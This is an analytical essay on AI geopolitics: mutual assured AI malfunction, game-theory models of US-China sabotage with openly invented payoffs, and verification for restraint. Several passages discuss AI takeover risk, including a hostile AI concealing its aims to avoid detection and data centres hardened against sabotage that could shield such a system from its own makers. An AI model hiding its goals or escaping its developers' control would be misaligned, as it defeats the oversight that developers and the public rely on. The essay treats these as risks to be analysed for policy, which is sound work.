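*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a way to stop any country from using superintelligence to seize control of the world, called "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM). If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They could start with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. The threat of sabotage is meant to deter states from trying. The proposal also includes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and strengthening each country's economy and armed forces.

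*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes MAIM as an analogue of mutually assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. But nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack that nobody could mistake for anything else, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first, based on evidence of what a rival's computers might soon be able to do.

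For the threat to work, a state has to:

1. detect a bid for dominance in time;
2. be able to do enough damage to stop it;
3. convince the rival that it really would strike;
4. convince the rival that it *won't* strike if the rival holds back.

Detecting a bid for dominance may be the hardest part, because a data centre training a superintelligence could look much like one training AI for office software. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one large AI project in 20 is a real bid for dominance. Intelligence agencies correctly flag 90 per cent of the real bids, but also flag 10 per cent of ordinary projects. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 45 real bids and 95 ordinary projects. A state that sabotaged every flagged project would be wrong about two times in three.

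False alarms also undermine the fourth condition. If ordinary projects get attacked anyway, holding back earns a country nothing.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a reply to the MAIM proposal, calls it compelling but objects to controlling AI through threats of war. It recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. The Rideout strategy is also a partial alternative, because it aims to make an advantage in AI less decisive, which would give rivals less reason for sabotage.

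MAIM is mainly a threat against governments, so its effect on a hostile AI would be indirect. It could delay superintelligence, giving researchers more time to make it safe. But an AI that hides its aims might not look like anyone's bid for dominance, and then its makers' rivals would have no reason to strike. A government that expects sabotage will also want to hide its data centres, bury them or surround them with air defences. These measures would protect a hostile AI from its makers' allies, and perhaps from its makers.

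### A game with two bad choices

In his 2026 article, Zweibelson raised the related danger that a country that seems close to AGI could provoke a first strike from a rival that fears being dominated forever. The rival might attack even if it didn't want a war, because it thought waiting would be worse.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), written for RAND, analyses this kind of problem with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. Its simplest model is a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Their economies grow most if both countries cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage.

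The following payoffs are invented to show how such a game works and are not Root's. The first number in each pair is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese one.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States sabotages** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by sabotaging and 3 by cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 by sabotaging and 0 by cooperating. Sabotage is better for the United States either way, and the same is true for China, so both countries end up with 1 when they could each have had 3 by cooperating.

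Root then made the model more realistic by adding repeated rounds, the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Each addition made competition and instability worse. The result for repeated rounds may seem surprising, because repetition often helps people cooperate by giving them a reason not to cheat a partner they will deal with again.

Repetition helps only if there is likely to be a next year, which is where beliefs about dates come in. Suppose each round of the invented game lasts a year and that AGI, when it arrives, will settle the rivalry and end the game. Let *d* be the chance that the game continues for another year, and *T* the payoff from sabotaging a country that is cooperating. If one act of sabotage ends cooperation for good, the expected totals are:

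- keep cooperating: 3 ÷ (1 − *d*)
- sabotage now: *T* + *d* ÷ (1 − *d*)

In the table above, *T* is 4. A wonder weapon might raise it to 9.

| Chance that AGI ends the game each year | *T* = 4: cooperate or sabotage | *T* = 9: cooperate or sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 72 (next year's chance by Laplace's rule) | 216 or 75 | 216 or 80 |
| 1 in 2 | 6 or 5 | 6 or 10 |

Cooperation fails only when leaders both expect AGI soon and see a large gain from cheating. If they expect AGI in many decades, even a wonder weapon isn't worth the years of sabotage that cheating would provoke. If they expect it next year but think it will bring only a modest advantage, cooperating is still slightly better. The participants in Two Moonshots reasoned similarly, recommending aggressive action because they believed in a first-mover advantage.

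Root found, however, that the two countries may have reason to cooperate on preventing AI's spread if competition raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both. Such a disaster could come from misuse of AI, its spread to dangerous groups or a system with bad goals.

The invented payoffs can show how large that risk must be to deter sabotage. In a single round with *T* at 4, sabotage gains a country one point whatever its rival does. Suppose each country would lose 20 points in a disaster, and each country that commits sabotage adds 6 percentage points to the chance of one. Sabotage then gains a country 1 point but loses it 1.2 on average, so it should cooperate even if its rival doesn't. If the added risk is only 4 percentage points, the average loss is 0.8 points and sabotage is again the better choice. With *T* at 9, sabotaging a cooperative rival gains 6 points, so the added risk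 would have to be above 30 percentage points to deter it.

Leaders who agree about when superintelligence will arrive and what the winner would gain can still disagree about whether to race if they differ on how likely AI is to turn against its makers. In a letter to the administration in May, Banks (2026) raised the possibility of one-sided restraint. He asked which AI policies the United States would want anyway for its own security, and should discuss with China "even if we knew they would cheat".

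### What belief in a near date does

If AGI seems close, the leading country is under pressure to finish before anyone can stop it. It might skip safety tests, hide its progress or hand more of the research to AI. The country behind has little time to steal the design, sabotage the project or attack it. If AGI seemed thirty years away, an attack would start a war and gain only a small delay, but if it seemed six months away, the same attack might look like the last chance to avoid permanent defeat.

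A country can speed up an arms race because it wrongly believes a rival is ahead. In the late 1950s many American politicians thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own faster. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the Soviet Union had only a few. A false report that China was twelve months from AGI could have the same effect, and the people best placed to judge such reports often benefit from alarming ones. The company in Two Moonshots, for example, wanted public money.

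A near date can also lead people to favour restraint. Someone who thinks the AI itself is the main danger would see having only a year left as a reason to stop both countries from building it, not to overtake one of them. RAND's Freedom of Action strategy favours buying time and building defences if the danger is close. A near date therefore tends to make people more committed to whichever response they already preferred. Planners who pass on a forecast of "AGI by 2027" without saying what they think AGI would do to its owner are omitting the information that determines how leaders will react.

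If military planning sets off a race, the added risk can outweigh the benefit of a good deal of preparation. The illustrative forecaster described earlier put the chance of a hostile singleton at 0.80 × 0.30 × 0.40, or 9.6 per cent. Suppose a race raises the chance of superintelligence by 2040 from 80 to 90 per cent and, by leaving developers less time for testing, raises the chance that a dominant system acts against its makers from 40 to 50 per cent. The total becomes 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.50, or 13.5 per cent. The planning would then have to prevent about 29 per cent of those takeovers to bring the risk back to 9.6 per cent.

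A race could also change the middle number. If two countries stay nearly level, they might keep each other's systems in check, which would lower the number. A single secret project of the kind Harrigan wants the Pentagon to consider could raise it by gathering the best researchers and chips in one place, although spies might find it harder to steal from.

Ten officers studying how to disconnect a system are very unlikely to make the danger worse, but a programme to defeat Chinese AI might, because China can't be sure it is defensive. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which measures that make one country feel safer threaten another, which then responds in kind.

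### Planning for restraint

Military planning can also make agreements possible. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* that people will keep meaningful control in a world with advanced AI only if rival countries have a relationship stable enough for them to build the necessary safeguards. On this view, security planners and AI safety researchers depend on each other's work. For example, a company can't spend an extra year on testing if its government expects to lose a war in the meantime.

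Restraint also needs verification, and armed forces and intelligence agencies have much of the relevant expertise. In his March letter, Banks asked how the United States could detect secret AI projects, and suggested looking at electricity use, cooling, flows of chips and the layout of buildings. He was worried about surprises from China, but the United States could use the same methods to check whether China was keeping a promise of restraint. China would need something similar to check on the United States. The superpowers similarly built spy satellites to find targets, but by 1972 were relying on them to verify the first treaty limiting nuclear missiles.

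The most detailed plan for restraint, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, includes a threat of destruction. Written by several of the forecasters behind AI 2027, it describes a world that delays superintelligence until 2040. Countries make all AI research public, let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction". The threat resembles MAIM, but it comes with openness and a plan for verification, which should make both false alarms and secret bids less likely. The plan depends on the United States and China agreeing to it, and they will have very little time to negotiate if AI takes over AI research in 2027.

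Smaller agreements take less time. An armed force could publish its list of decisions that no AI may take alone and invite its rivals to match it. The United States and China already agree on one such decision, since presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons.
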